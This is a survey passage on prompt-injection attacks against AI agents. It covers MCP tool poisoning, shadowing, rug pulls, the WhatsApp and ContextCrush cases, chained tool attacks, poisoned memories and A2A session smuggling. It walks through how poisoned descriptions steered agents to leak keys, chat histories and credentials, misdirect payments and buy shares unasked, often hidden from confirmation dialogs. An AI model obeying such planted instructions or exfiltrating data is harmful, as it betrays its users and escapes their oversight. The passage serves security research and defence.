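In Invariant Labs' demonstration, the server offered a tool for adding two numbers that also accepted a piece of text. The tool's description instructed the agent to read the user's private login key and a settings file that often holds credentials for other servers, and to pass their contents as that text. When the researchers tried it on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, the agent read the files and sent their contents to the server by calling the addition tool. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog hid the argument containing the key, even in the expanded view, so the user saw only a request to add two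 numbers.

Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) presents a poisoned tool description that has no effect until the user types a common phrase such as "thank you". The model then sends the attacker the conversation up to that point. Testing the tool without typing the phrase will not reveal the attack.

### Shadowing

In shadowing, a tool description on the attacker's server changes how the agent uses a tool on a trusted server. The attacker needs no access to the trusted server.

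Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server with an email tool and a malicious server with a tool for adding numbers. The addition tool's description included a claim that all email had to go to a particular address for technical reasons. The agent sent every email to that address, even when the user had named a different recipient. The user saw the agent use the trusted email tool, but the wrong address appeared only in the call's arguments.

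The currency converter could mislead the invoice agent in the same way. Its description might include a false instruction that payments abroad must pass through a certain clearing account. The clerk could check the bank's server and the payment tool thoroughly and find no fault in either, because the instruction is in the description of a tool that the agent never used for the payment.

### Rug pulls

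In a rug pull, the attacker offers a harmless tool, waits for the user to approve it, and then changes its description. The agent loads the new version the next time it fetches the tool list. Lotfi and colleagues note that many clients never recheck a definition they have already accepted, so the user usually sees no sign of the change.

Invariant Labs compares this to package registries, where a malicious update can follow a good release. A remote MCP server makes the switch even easier because it can send a different tool list whenever a client asks, without the user installing an update. A client could catch the change by pinning the approved definition, which means storing a fingerprint of it and checking later definitions against that fingerprint. Shaikh and Montaruli found no framework that compared successive lists.

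They reported this and related weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected all five reports. The maintainers of MCP's software kit replied that the host application should protect users by reviewing tool calls. LangChain, the most downloaded of the eleven frameworks, said of its own code, "This is not the appropriate place for any sort of validation." Microsoft and deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, answered that their software treats a connected server as trusted. That trust is reasonable when a company writes its own servers, but much less so when an employee installs one from a public registry.

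### Winning the choice among similar tools

An agent may have several tools that do the same job, such as two invoice parsers, and it chooses between them largely by their descriptions. An attacker can therefore try to get a malicious tool chosen by describing it more attractively than the others, without hiding any command in the description. If the agent chooses the malicious parser, every invoice passes through it, while the clerk sees only that the agent has parsed the invoice.

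There is less evidence on this than on hidden instructions. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) tested seven MCP clients in November 2025 with a tool whose description claimed priority over every other server's tools. The tool logged the user's requests and the agent's tool use. Cursor's agent accepted the claim and ran the tool first over several sessions. Four clients blocked the attack, while Claude Desktop and Langflow would run the tool only if the user asked for it. The description was a crude claim of authority, though, so the test shows little about how an agent would choose between two plausible parsers.

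Other researchers have studied subtler methods. A longer paper from the same group, *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), mentions a "Direct Preference Manipulation Attack" that another team tested on several models. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) cites ToolHijacker, which treats the wording of a tool's documentation as an optimisation problem, so an attacker can search for effective wording instead of guessing.

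Sometimes the agent framework determines which tool is available before the model reads anything. In 14 of the 45 attack scenarios that Shaikh and Montaruli tested, the malicious tool had the same name as a legitimate one. The framework Pydantic AI refuses to register duplicate names, so these attacks failed immediately. Five other frameworks either failed or dropped one of the two tools when names collided, so the researchers configured their tests to keep the malicious one.

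A filter would struggle to detect this kind of manipulation, because honest developers also write descriptions to get their tools chosen. Qu and colleagues' Judgment Integrity would require that empty praise not affect which tool the agent chooses. But a claim of higher accuracy is relevant if true, and the agent usually cannot check it.

### The WhatsApp demonstration

On 7 April 2025, six days after naming tool poisoning, Invariant Labs published an attack that combined shadowing with a rug pull. Willison called it even more concerning than the addition tool. *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an agent, such as the one in Cursor or Claude Desktop, connected to two servers. A trusted server let the agent read and send the user's WhatsApp messages. The researchers, acting as the attacker, controlled the other server.

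When the malicious server first started, it offered a tool that returned a random fact of the day. The tool's description was accurate, and the user approved it. The second time the server started, it supplied a new description for the same tool. Under this description, outgoing WhatsApp messages had to go to a number that would supposedly forward them but represented the attacker's phone, and each message had to include recent chats, supposedly to prove the user's identity.

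When the user next asked to send a message, the agent called the genuine WhatsApp tool but entered the attacker's number as the recipient and added the chat history to the message. The agent could leak only what was already in its context, but that could be the user's entire history. WhatsApp's encryption didn't prevent the leak because the agent could already read the messages.

Both Cursor and Claude Desktop required the user to confirm each tool call, but confirmation did not expose the attack. The user had approved the fact tool while its description was harmless, and the client did not notify them when the description changed. The agent never called the fact tool during the attack, so the tool did not appear in any later dialog. The user saw a dialog to approve sending a WhatsApp message, which they wanted to do. It showed a phone number instead of a contact's name. The message looked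 like a short greeting because the stolen history was hidden past the right edge of the box.

Approving tools one at a time makes sense only if each tool's behaviour depends on that tool alone. In this attack, the malicious text came from one server and the harmful action went through another. Running the malicious server in isolation would not have helped, because its code did nothing harmful. An attentive user would have had a real chance to stop the attack if the dialog had shown the whole message, so the interface was partly at fault. Seven months later, Huang and colleagues found that users of Claude Desktop and Cline still had to scroll sideways to see a call's full arguments.

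On 9 April Invariant Labs added a version of the attack with no malicious server. The attacker sent the target a WhatsApp message containing similar instructions. The agent read it while listing chats, then leaked information about the user's contacts. The researchers had to adapt the wording to fit the tool's output and found this attack slightly harder. They suggest that models may give tool results less authority than tool descriptions, and that results are less prominent in the context. Wang and colleagues assume that results are more prominent, because they are the newest text the model has read. Neither group tested its explanation directly.

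Invariant Labs showed that the attack could work but did not report how often it worked. The company also promoted a scanner for MCP servers in the same post.

### How often poisoned descriptions work

Two large benchmarks measure how often these attacks succeed. Wang and colleagues built MCPTox from the tools of 45 real servers and added a poisoned tool to each agent's list. In every case, the harmful action had to go through a legitimate tool, so the results mostly measure shadowing. Shaikh and Montaruli ran their tests in July 2026 with two small servers of their own, one legitimate and one malicious. Their agents actually carried out the tool calls, and a stand-in for the attacker's machine recorded what reached it.

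| | MCPTox | Shaikh and Montaruli |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate servers and tools | 45 servers, 353 tools | 1 server, 5 tools |
| Models | 20 settings, some of them the same model with reasoning on or off | 18 models, each run through up to 11 frameworks and a direct connection |
| Attacks | 1,348 cases | 45 scenarios, making 9,720 combinations |
| What counts as success | The model writes the harmful call | The agent sends a call aimed at the attacker or reads a planted file, or the attacker's machine receives a request |
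| Overall success rate | 36.5% | 22.9% |
| Lowest and highest by model | 5.1% and 72.8% | 0.4% and 49.7% |
| Explicit refusals | Under 3% for every model | 223 in 530 runs for Claude Opus 4.8 |

Wang and colleagues give the total as 1,348, but their breakdown by type of attack adds up to 1,497. The most successful type altered a parameter of a call the user wanted, such as an email's recipient, and worked 46.7% of the time. The two types that made the agent call a different tool worked 36.7% and 26.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest a changed parameter is harder for the model to detect because the call still matches the request.

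In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, the planted secret reached the attacker's machine in only 12.1% of successful attacks, or about 2.8% of all scored runs. These figures probably understate the danger. In about half of the successful attacks, the agent sent its call to a tool on the malicious server, which gave a dummy reply and passed nothing on. A real attacker would have kept whatever the call contained.

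The two studies also differ on whether more capable models are safer. Wang and colleagues concluded that capable models are often easier to exploit because they follow instructions better. Their strongest evidence is that turning on Qwen3's reasoning mode raised the attack success rate at all four model sizes, for example from 23.7% to 58.5% for the 32-billion-parameter model. Their evidence on size is weaker, because the 14-billion model resisted more attacks than the 8-billion model, and the largest resisted more than the 32-billion model. Some weak models may also have low rates because they can't carry out the attack rather than because they resist it.

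By July 2026, attack success rates were below 2% for Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, compared with 12.5% for the older Haiku 4.5 and 14.5% for Sonnet 4.5. Mistral's rate rose from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for Mistral Large 3. Shaikh and Montaruli think the main cause is how much each developer invests in safety training. That fits the results, but they had no direct measure of this investment.

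In four of the ten runs where Claude Sonnet 5 failed, the model identified the tool description as a prompt injection but still made the harmful call.

### From benchmarks to products

Two complete runs of Shaikh and Montaruli's tests differed by only 0.1 percentage points overall, and 93.5% of the individual verdicts matched. But results can vary widely between benchmarks. Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70.9% of the time in MCPTox and 3.6% of the time in the July tests, which used different attack texts, tools and scoring. A model can also look secure because it uses tools poorly in a particular setup, and Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how often the models completed the user's task when there was no attack.

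Like AgentDojo's fixed attack text, the July scenarios probably understate how often an attacker who can keep trying new wording would succeed. They came from published techniques, so some developers may have trained their models on similar ones. Shaikh and Montaruli cite an automated method for writing poisoned descriptions, MCP-ITP, whose creators reported a success rate of 84.2%.

In other ways, the benchmarks may overestimate the risk. They send the agent a single request with nobody watching, whereas a finished product may restrict file access or ask for confirmation. The November 2025 tests by Huang and colleagues are more informative here because they used real products. Besides the logging tool, the researchers tried poisoned descriptions containing instructions to read sensitive files, create a deceptive link or run a script from the internet. Cursor failed all four tests. Claude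 Desktop blocked three of the attacks and partly resisted the logging tool. The researchers reported one verdict per product for each attack and no success rates, so it is unclear how often a blocked attack would succeed on another try.

Huang and colleagues conclude from these tests, in the longer paper, that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. Their comparison can't establish this, because most of the clients ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 while Cursor, the worst performer, ran its own default selection of models. In addition, several of the successful defences were refusals by the model.

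Shaikh and Montaruli found that the model mattered most. Averaged over all the models, nine of their twelve setups had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. But these averages hide large differences for some models. Across those nine setups, the success rate against Llama 4 Maverick varied by 36.5 percentage points. Frameworks also differ from finished products, so a company choosing an invoice agent would need to test a model with its own client, permissions and servers before treating a rate of 0.4% as the risk in its own system. It could still reasonably use these benchmarks to rule out a model that fails half the time.

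## How one poisoned result affects later calls

The tests described so far mostly measure whether an agent takes one harmful action. But a false or hostile result stays in the context, so it can cause harm several calls after it arrives, or weeks later if the agent saves it to memory.

### One false account number

Suppose a thief copies a real supplier's invoice for £4,200, keeping the correct order number but changing the bank account. In the covering email, the thief writes that the supplier has changed banks and asks the department to update its records. The parser extracts the figures accurately, and they enter the context next to the clerk's request.

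The thief's message now affects which tools the agent chooses. The order number gives the agent a reason to search the database, and the notice of new bank details gives it a reason to edit the supplier's record, even though the clerk never mentioned that record. The invoice also supplies the values for those calls.

| Call | What the thief supplied | Why the call looks legitimate on its own |
|---|---|---|
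| Parse the attachment | The whole file | The agent's job is to open invoices |
| Search the order database | The order number | The search changes nothing and finds a real order |
| Update the supplier's record | The new account number | Suppliers do change banks, and the agent has permission to edit the record |
| Hand over the payment | The account number | The amount matches the order, and the account matches the supplier's record |
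| Pay | The account number | The request comes from the company's own agent, with valid credentials |
| Pay the same supplier next month | Nothing new | The account matches both the record and an earlier payment |

The record update does the most damage. A careful company might compare the account in each payment with the supplier's record, but the two match because the agent has copied the thief's number into the record. To find the fraud, someone would have to trace the number from the record back to the email, and the payment call contains nothing to help them do that. If the real supplier then sends an invoice with its true account number, the agent may treat that number as suspicious.

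### Harmless calls that add up to harm

The calls in the invoice theft are harmful only because the account number is wrong. Sometimes every value is genuine and the harm comes from the combination of calls. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to compress a patent application into a ZIP archive, delete the original as a duplicate, and then clear out old ZIP files to free disk space. Each request is routine, but together they destroy the only copy of the document.

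STAC (Sequential Tool Attack Chaining) produces such sequences automatically. A language model plans a chain of two to six tool calls in which every call but the last is harmless. A second component runs each call in a simulated environment and repairs any that fail. Another model then writes innocent-sounding user requests that would lead to all the calls except the last. The agent under test starts from a conversation history built from these requests and the recorded results, so the earlier steps appear to be already done. A planning model then has up to three turns to prompt the agent to make the final call, and a judge model assesses whether the attack succeeded.

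The researchers built 483 cases from 66 simulated environments, including banking, travel and office work, and tested eight models on them. On average, the attack fully succeeded in 80.0% of cases after one turn and 91.2% after three. After three turns, the rate was 93.4% for GPT-4.1. Magistral-Small had the lowest rate, 77.8%, and was sometimes unable to carry out the request. Agents explicitly refused in fewer than 4% of cases. All eight models date from mid-2025 or earlier.

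Composition explains only part of this success. On a subset of 390 cases, the full method succeeded 95.1% of the time, about 22 percentage points more than a single request for the same final goal, which succeeded 72.8% of the time. In a further test on 32 tasks, the attacker worked against live MCP servers for files and web browsing and had to discover what they contained. The full method then succeeded 35.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% when the planning model improvised without a tested chain. These lower figures are a better guide to what an outsider with little knowledge of the system could achieve.

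STAC's attacker also has more access than the thief in the invoice example, because the attacker types requests as the user. The early steps come from a fabricated history, so the agents never had a chance to refuse them. Li and colleagues leave injection through outside content to future work, so their rates don't measure how often a poisoned document could lead an agent through such a sequence. Their results do show that a safeguard can miss the harm if it judges each request separately.

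Li and colleagues wrote a system prompt that required GPT-4.1 to weigh the harms and benefits of each call in light of the conversation so far, but it gave limited protection. The attack's first-turn success rate fell from 87.4% to 58.6%, then climbed to 86.7% by the third turn. With ToolShield, which supplements the prompt with guidelines drawn from earlier attacks, the final rate was 78.1%. With both defences, the model that the attacker is trying to persuade still decides whether to make each call.

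### ContextCrush: from documentation to stolen credentials

A single poisoned result can supply a whole sequence of calls. Context7, an MCP server from Upstash, gives coding agents such as Cursor and Claude Code up-to-date documentation for software libraries. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* reports that Noma Labs found a flaw in Context7 and named the flaw ContextCrush. The server had more than 8 million downloads, which doesn't measure how many people used it.

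The weakness was in Context7's "Custom Rules" feature, which let a library's maintainers add instructions for AI assistants. Context7 passed these instructions on without checking them, according to SC Media's *Context7 MCP Server flaw could allow malicious instructions for AI assistants*. An attacker could register a fake library, write malicious rules for it and wait for a developer's agent to look it up.

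NVD's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes the rest of the chain. A developer's agent makes a routine request for documentation and receives the planted instructions with the answer. It then reads the project's environment files, where developers often keep passwords and access keys, and sends the credentials to a service the attacker controls. The instructions could also make the agent delete files on the developer's machine.

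Coding agents routinely fetch documentation, read local files and contact web services. The theft depends on how one call's result feeds the next. The agent takes its plan from the documentation and fills the outgoing message with data from the environment file. Blocking either the file access or the outgoing message would prevent the theft, even if the agent had accepted the planted rules.

Infosecurity Magazine calls the flaw critical, while VulnCheck's *context7 prompt injection via custom ai instructions* rates it medium, at 6.4 out of 10. VulnCheck assigns no damage to Context7 itself and high damage to the systems beyond it, which fits an attack that does all its harm in later calls. Upstash has patched the flaw, and PointGuard AI, a security vendor, reports no confirmed real-world attacks using it at the time of disclosure.

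### Poisoned memories

An attack confined to the agent's context normally ends with the session. But many agents keep a memory, such as a file of notes or a searchable database, and a poisoned entry there can outlast the email or web page it came from. *Bad Memory* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of memory, both of which attackers can target: memory that the agent's software manages out of the user's sight, and files such as CLAUDE.md, which the user can read and the agent helps to maintain.

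An early study, *AgentPoison* (2024) by Chen, Xiang and colleagues, planted entries in an agent's memory or knowledge base. When a user's request contained a trigger phrase, the agent's search returned the planted entry, which then steered its plan. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* that this attack assumed the attacker could edit the store directly. Later work dropped that assumption and had the agent write the bad entry itself during its normal work. Deng, Gui and Zhang (2026) note in *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* that shared memory adds to the danger, because all the users or services that draw on it can retrieve the same entry.

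Xie and colleagues call the newer attack cross-session stored prompt injection. They compare it to a web attack in which someone saves malicious code on a site and the code runs when another person later opens the page. The attack on the agent has four stages. In the invoice example, the agent reads the thief's email (injection), saves the account number (persistence), loads it in a later session (incorporation) and pays it (activation). The thief doesn't need to know when the payment will happen or how the clerk will word the request.

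To measure these stages, the researchers built 486 cases around a simulated shop, travel service and finance department. The agent first received the attacker's request and could save something from it. They then ended the session, deleted the conversation, kept the stored files and gave a new session an ordinary request. An attack's overall success rate is the product of three rates:

overall success = write rate × re-entry rate × activation rate

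The write rate is the share of attempts in which the agent saved the attack. The re-entry rate is the share of saved attacks that reached the later session's context, and the activation rate is the share of those that achieved the attacker's aim. In the finance results, different models failed in different ways.

| Model | Write | Re-entry | Activation | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98.8% | 98.7% | 75.4% | 73.6% |
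| GPT-5-mini | 68.2% | 97.0% | 63.2% | 41.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 50.0% | 100.0% | 77.8% | 38.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 64.2% | 77.3% | 62.3% | 30.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.2% | 71.2% | 23.3% | 14.8% |

GLM-5.1 saved only half of the attacks to memory but acted on most of those it saved, while Llama-3.1-8B saved nearly nine in ten and seldom acted on them. A company using GLM-5.1 would gain most from controlling what the agent does with its memories. Stricter rules on what the agent can save would matter more for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which saved almost all of the attacks.

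Across all three settings, Xie and colleagues found an average overall success rate of 41.9%, but the rate varied greatly with the attacker's aim. Attacks that planted a false fact succeeded 73.6% of the time, compared with 35.5% for attacks that changed an action and 6.8% for attacks that changed a preference. They suggest that a model readily accepts a stored fact as background, while a planted preference has to override the criteria the model is already using. A supplier's account number is a fact, so the invoice agent is exposed to the type of attack that succeeded most often.

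Where an entry was stored also affected whether it re-entered the context. Entries in files that the software loads at the start of every session always did, while entries that the agent had to search for did so only about half the time. The rest usually failed to re-enter because the agent never ran the search.

Four open-source prompt-injection filters gave little protection. The best flagged 14.8% of attacks when the attacks first arrived and 36.2% when they reappeared in the later session. Such filters examine one interaction at a time, and a stored note with a supplier's bank details looks the same whether they are true or false.

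*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a user may have no reason to suspect a poisoned memory. In one example, an imported note contains an instruction to name Harbor Clearing as the recipient in future expense summaries. The agent saves this as a rule, and someone later removes the note. In a new session, the user asks for a routine summary, and the agent produces a complete one that names Harbor Clearing instead of the correct recipient, Northstar Travel.

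The researchers ran the benchmark's 288 cases on the agent systems OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the agent had saved a rule planted in outside content, it followed the rule in 59.4% to 76.4% of later sessions, depending on the setup. On average, in 55.7% of sessions the agent followed the rule, finished the user's task and showed no unusual behaviour. In a separate test with Claude Code, four unrelated sessions between the attack and the later task reduced the rate only slightly, from 70.0% to 60.0% with GPT-5 and from 62.5% to 50.0% with Gemini.

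These rates exclude cases in which the agent saved nothing. The first session also asked the agent to adopt a working convention, and repeated the request if the agent hadn't saved it. The main results therefore show what happens once the agent has saved a bad memory, but are much weaker evidence of how easily a stranger's email could make it save one.

### Recording where a memory came from

Digitally signing each memory entry could expose unauthorised additions and changes, but it would not catch the false account number in the invoice example, because the agent itself saves that number and its signature would be genuine. In *MemLineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) propose recording what each entry was derived from as well as who wrote it.

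When the agent saves a note, MemLineage records which earlier entries the note drew on and weights each link from 0 to 1 by how strongly the entry influenced the note. If the weight of a link to an untrusted entry is above a set threshold, the new note also becomes untrusted, and the label passes to later notes in the same way. The agent can still use an untrusted note to answer a question, but a separate program blocks sensitive calls, such as payments or outgoing emails, when the memories behind them include an untrusted note. Information-flow control uses similar labels, and MemLineage keeps its labels attached to notes between sessions.

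Ouyang and Hou first ran scripted versions of three memory attacks. All three succeeded with no defence, two succeeded against signatures alone, and none against MemLineage. Because the scripts fixed the attacks in advance and gave every link full weight, the test confirms the design's logic but doesn't show how often it would work in practice.

The tests of MemLineage with live models were small. In one, an agent summarised an outside document into memory and recalled the summary in a later session. GPT-5.3-codex made the attacker's call in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none of 20 with MemLineage. With so few trials, the true rate under MemLineage could still be as high as 16%.

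MemLineage was also tested on six banking tasks adapted from AgentDojo, including one in which a user asks the agent to pay a bill and an injected instruction changes the account. With an agent deliberately set up to trust tool output, the attack succeeded in all six tests without a defence and in none with MemLineage. However, when MemLineage simply refused the malicious action, the agent completed only two of the six user tasks, the same number as with no defence. It completed four with a version of MemLineage that replaced the attacker's values with values from a trusted bill.

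The researchers took the trusted bill data from the benchmark's answers. A real company would need its own reliable source, because all invoices come from outside and a strict rule would otherwise block every invoice payment. The natural source is the supplier's record, but the agent in the invoice example could overwrite it. MemLineage would therefore need a register of suppliers that the agent can't change based on an email.

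The method also depends on complete and accurate links. If the agent saves a note without recording its source, the default settings treat the note as trusted. Weak links cause a similar problem. Suppose the first summary of a hostile document has a link of weight 0.9, and each further summary has a link 0.7 times as strong as the one before. The fifth link then has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. If the threshold is 0.3, this link is too weak to carry the untrusted label, and the payment can go through.

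Stricter settings closed these gaps in Ouyang and Hou's scripted tests, but refusing sensitive actions based on notes with no recorded source also blocked a legitimate instruction that the user had saved directly. The main tests did not include an attacker who adapts to the defence, and such an attacker would have good reason to try to weaken the links.

### Comparing agent designs

A simpler remedy is to remove the agent's long-term memory. Puppala and colleagues tried this in AgentFence, their comparison of eight agent designs. They gave every design the same model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and the same 91 research questions, then introduced 14 types of attack gradually over each conversation.

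They counted a security break when the log showed the agent crossing a boundary, for example by making an unauthorised tool call, treating an outsider's text as an order or saving a corrupted goal. They counted a wrong answer only if they could trace it to the attack. The table gives each design's break rate, averaged over the types of attack that applied to it.

| Design | Mean security break rate |
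|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 51% |
| CrewAI | 48% |
| BabyAGI | 45% |
| OpenDevin | 42% |
| Deep-Researcher | 39% |
| Open-Researcher | 36% |
| LlamaIndex | 34% |
| LangGraph | 29% |

Puppala and colleagues link the higher rates to broader tool access, more automatic retries and weaker separation between planning, memory and tools. The designs differ in several of these respects at once, so the ranking alone can't show which matters most. In their more informative tests of single changes, removing persistent memory from two of the designs cut breaks from poisoned documents and manipulated plans by up to 35%.

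Looser limits on spending and tool use made little difference to those two types of attack, but they raised the break rate from 58% to 81% for attacks that run up the operator's costs. Tight limits can therefore reduce waste without doing much to stop an agent from building on a false result.

The figures for individual attack types are inconsistent. Puppala and colleagues label all eight designs as breaking under direct prompt injection in at least 30% of runs, yet they report an average below 20% for the same attack. The tests also used an old model on question-answering tasks, so the break rates are weak evidence of how often a current agent would misdirect a payment.

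### Small risks over many reads

Even a low chance of harm from each result can become substantial for an agent that reads hundreds of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of the items an agent reads carry an attack and that 20% of attacks succeed. The chance that any one read leads to a successful attack is 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002, or one in 500. The chance of at least one success in 100 reads is

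1 − (1 − 0.002)^100 ≈ 0.18

or about 18%. Over 1,000 reads it rises to about 86%.

This calculation assumes that the reads are independent. In practice, the same attack text may turn up many times, and a model that resists it once may resist it every time. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model falls for every copy of the text and an 80% chance that it resists every copy. There is a 63% chance that 100 reads include the attack, so the chance of at least one success drops to about 13% (20% of 63%).

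A targeted attack breaks the assumption more dangerously, because a thief who knows the accounts department's address can send the attack straight to the agent, and the 1% no longer applies. If the agent reads ten such emails and each has an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%.

The thief can also raise the 20% by fitting the attack to the agent's task. In a controlled test with GPT-5, Wang and colleagues made the attacker's promoted option more relevant to the user's request. The share of decisions that favored the attacker rose by 25 percentage points in OpenClaw and 20 in Claude Code. Memory also links the reads, because one saved account number can misdirect many later payments.

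## How poisoning passes between agents

The agent that reads the supplier's email cannot make payments, so it has to ask the payment agent. The thief's account number reaches the bank only if the payment agent accepts the request. Whether it does depends on how the two agents find each other, what they exchange, and whose authority the payment agent uses.

### Delegation through A2A

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard that connects agents to each other, rather than to tools as MCP does. Google donated it to the Linux Foundation, according to the A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol*. The agents may belong to different companies and be built on different software, and they cooperate without access to each other's memory, tools or plans. This keeps a company's internal workings private, but it also means an agent that receives a request can't inspect the reasons behind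 it.

Delegation starts with an agent card, a structured document that gives an agent's name, skills, network address and login requirements. Under the A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the clerk's agent can find the payment agent's card at a standard web address, in a catalogue of agents, or in its own settings. Ghumare (2026) notes in the developer guide *A2A v1.0* that a card describes skills only loosely, through names, tags and examples. A model, or a routing table written by the developer, still has to decide which agent suits the task.

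If a model decides which agent to call, the text of the agent card enters its context just as a tool description does. Unit 42, the research group of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, lists versions of tool poisoning, shadowing and rug pulls that use agent cards.

The clerk's agent then sends a message containing text, files or structured data. The payment agent can open a task, and both agents use the task's ID to track the work until it ends. Each message has the role "user" or "agent", and the side making the request is the "user". The payment agent therefore receives a request labelled "user", even though the clerk neither wrote nor saw it.

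The payment agent must authenticate the credentials sent with the request, which in this case confirms that the clerk's agent is calling. It then applies its own rules about what that caller may ask for, because the specification leaves authorisation to each implementation.

The payment agent also sends text back. It may return a finished result, such as a receipt, or pause to request a missing detail, a login or a person's approval. The clerk's agent adds these replies to its context, so whenever it delegates a task, it also takes in text from the agent that does the work.

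### A valid request for the wrong payment

Suppose the clerk's agent has accepted the forged invoice as genuine. It sends the payment agent a request to pay a real supplier £4,200 for a real order, but the request gives the thief's account number. The connection is encrypted, the credentials are genuine, the clerk's agent has permission to request supplier payments, and every field is in the right format. The payment agent could catch the fraud only by comparing the account number with a record that the thief's email had not changed.

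An attacker who had taken over the clerk's agent could send the same message. The payment agent cannot tell an agent under an attacker's control from one that someone has misled, and Unit 42 notes that developers often design agents to trust their collaborators by default.

Not all researchers count such a case as an attack on a multi-agent system. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, uses that category only when interaction between agents is central to the compromise. The forged invoice is borderline by this test. A single agent with access to both the mailbox and the bank would have made the same payment, but the handover hides the email from the agent that pays.

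### Impersonation

Both agents in the forged-invoice case are genuine, but an attacker can also impersonate either one. An attacker posing as the clerk's agent could request payments without a forged invoice, while one posing as the payment agent would receive the company's payment details and could send back a false confirmation.

Ghumare describes a form of shadowing in which an attacker impersonates the payment agent by copying its card and changing only the network address. The clerk's agent sees a familiar name and list of skills and sends the task to the attacker's server. Unit 42 adds that a rogue agent can use a name that differs from the real one by a letter or two.

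Impersonation and session smuggling need different remedies, although the security vendor Pillar Security puts them under one heading in *Agent Session Smuggling and A2A Identity Impersonation*. An impostor gives a false identity, but the hostile agent in Unit 42's smuggling demonstrations can use its own name throughout.

### Authority that grows or loses its origin

A company might deliberately withhold its bank login from the email-reading agent, but that agent can still use the login indirectly by writing to another agent that has it. *A Taxonomy of Attack Vectors and Defense Strategies for Agentic Supply Chain Runtime* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Ji and others on this kind of privilege escalation, in which a component with few privileges triggers a highly privileged tool by asking another agent in ordinary language.

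The request's origin can be lost at the same time. The bank records a payment from the payment agent, and the payment agent records a task from the clerk's agent. Unless the system is designed to pass on more information, neither record mentions the email. It is then hard to enforce a rule that the payment agent should act only on the clerk's wishes, because everything the agent receives appears to come from the clerk's side.

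A2A lets agents send a request for approval back up the chain. If a payment needs a person's consent, the payment agent pauses its task and explains what it needs. The clerk's agent can then pause its own task and pass the request to the clerk. This restores some human authority, but the clerk may be relying on an explanation from an agent that the thief has already misled.

Ghumare stresses that the pause does not authorise anything, and an approval obtained during one pause does not automatically cover later messages about the same task. If credentials travel through the chain of messages, every agent along the way can read them. The specification advises sending them directly to the agent that needs them, or tying them to that agent so the others can't use them.

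### Agent session smuggling

An agent doing delegated work can also corrupt the agent that delegated it. *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (Underhill, November 2025) reports one such attack, which Unit 42 named agent session smuggling. The victim's agent opens a session with an ordinary request. Before answering, the hostile agent sends extra questions or instructions, adapting them to the replies it gets. It then returns the expected answer, which is usually all the user sees.

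Unit 42 built two demonstrations in which a hostile research assistant attacked a financial assistant. In one, the user looked up an investment portfolio and then asked for news about the AI market. The financial assistant delegated the news request to the research assistant, which replied with a series of apparently harmless clarifying questions. By the time the news arrived, the financial assistant had disclosed its system prompt, its tool specifications and the user's earlier conversation. Its log contained 17 entries between the original request and the final result.

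In the other demonstration, the research assistant got the financial assistant to buy ten shares that the user had not asked for. The attacker needed to know which tools the financial assistant had, and could have learned this through the first attack. The user still received a normal news summary. Unit 42 could see the intermediate steps because it used a developer's interface, but a typical customer's chat window would hide them.

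These demonstrations show that the attack is possible but don't measure how often it would work, and Unit 42 had not seen it in use. The researchers found no flaw in A2A itself, since any protocol that lets agents hold a continuing conversation allows the same attack. The attacker also has to get the victim to connect to a hostile agent, which is less likely when one administrator controls every agent. In the invoice example, a supplier's agent answering questions about an order would be a greater danger than the company's own payment agent.

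Unit 42 suggests comparing each incoming instruction with the user's original request and ending the session if the conversation drifts off topic. This should catch a share purchase during a request for news. But it would probably miss a supplier's agent mentioning a new bank account while discussing an invoice, because that message is on topic.

### The CrewAI and AutoGen tests

In a separate project, Unit 42 built the same investment assistant twice, in the open-source agent frameworks CrewAI and AutoGen. Both versions had the same instructions, language models and tools. A coordinating agent dealt with the customer and divided the work between a news agent, which could search and read the web, and a stock agent, which could query the portfolio database, trade shares and run code.

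The researchers tried nine attack scenarios on both versions. All three agents were genuine, and in most scenarios the attacker was a customer typing requests. Customers could address only the coordinator, but it would typically forward a request to whichever agent the customer named. Through it, an attacker could ask the other agents for their private instructions and tool specifications.

Sometimes the attacker did not need to name an agent. In one scenario, the customer asked for "news" from an internal company server. The coordinator treated this as a normal news request and passed it to the news agent, whose web reader had unrestricted network access. In other scenarios, the attacker used the stock agent's code tool to reach credentials, or a flaw in the database tool to read another customer's records. In another, a malicious web page led the assistant to leak the user's conversation.

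Unit 42 concluded that most of the weaknesses came from poor design, configuration and tools, regardless of framework. Its suggested fixes support this. For eight of the nine scenarios, it recommends stricter agent instructions and content filters, often alongside other measures. For the other, a flaw that exposed other customers' records, it recommends only scanning the tool for vulnerabilities, because the tool checks access incorrectly.

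The tests provide little guidance on how many agents to use or how to arrange them, because they used only one arrangement of three agents. None of the three was a planted hostile agent, so the tests cannot show what share of compromised agents a system can tolerate. The coordinator was well placed to supervise because it handled every customer request, but it relayed the attacks.

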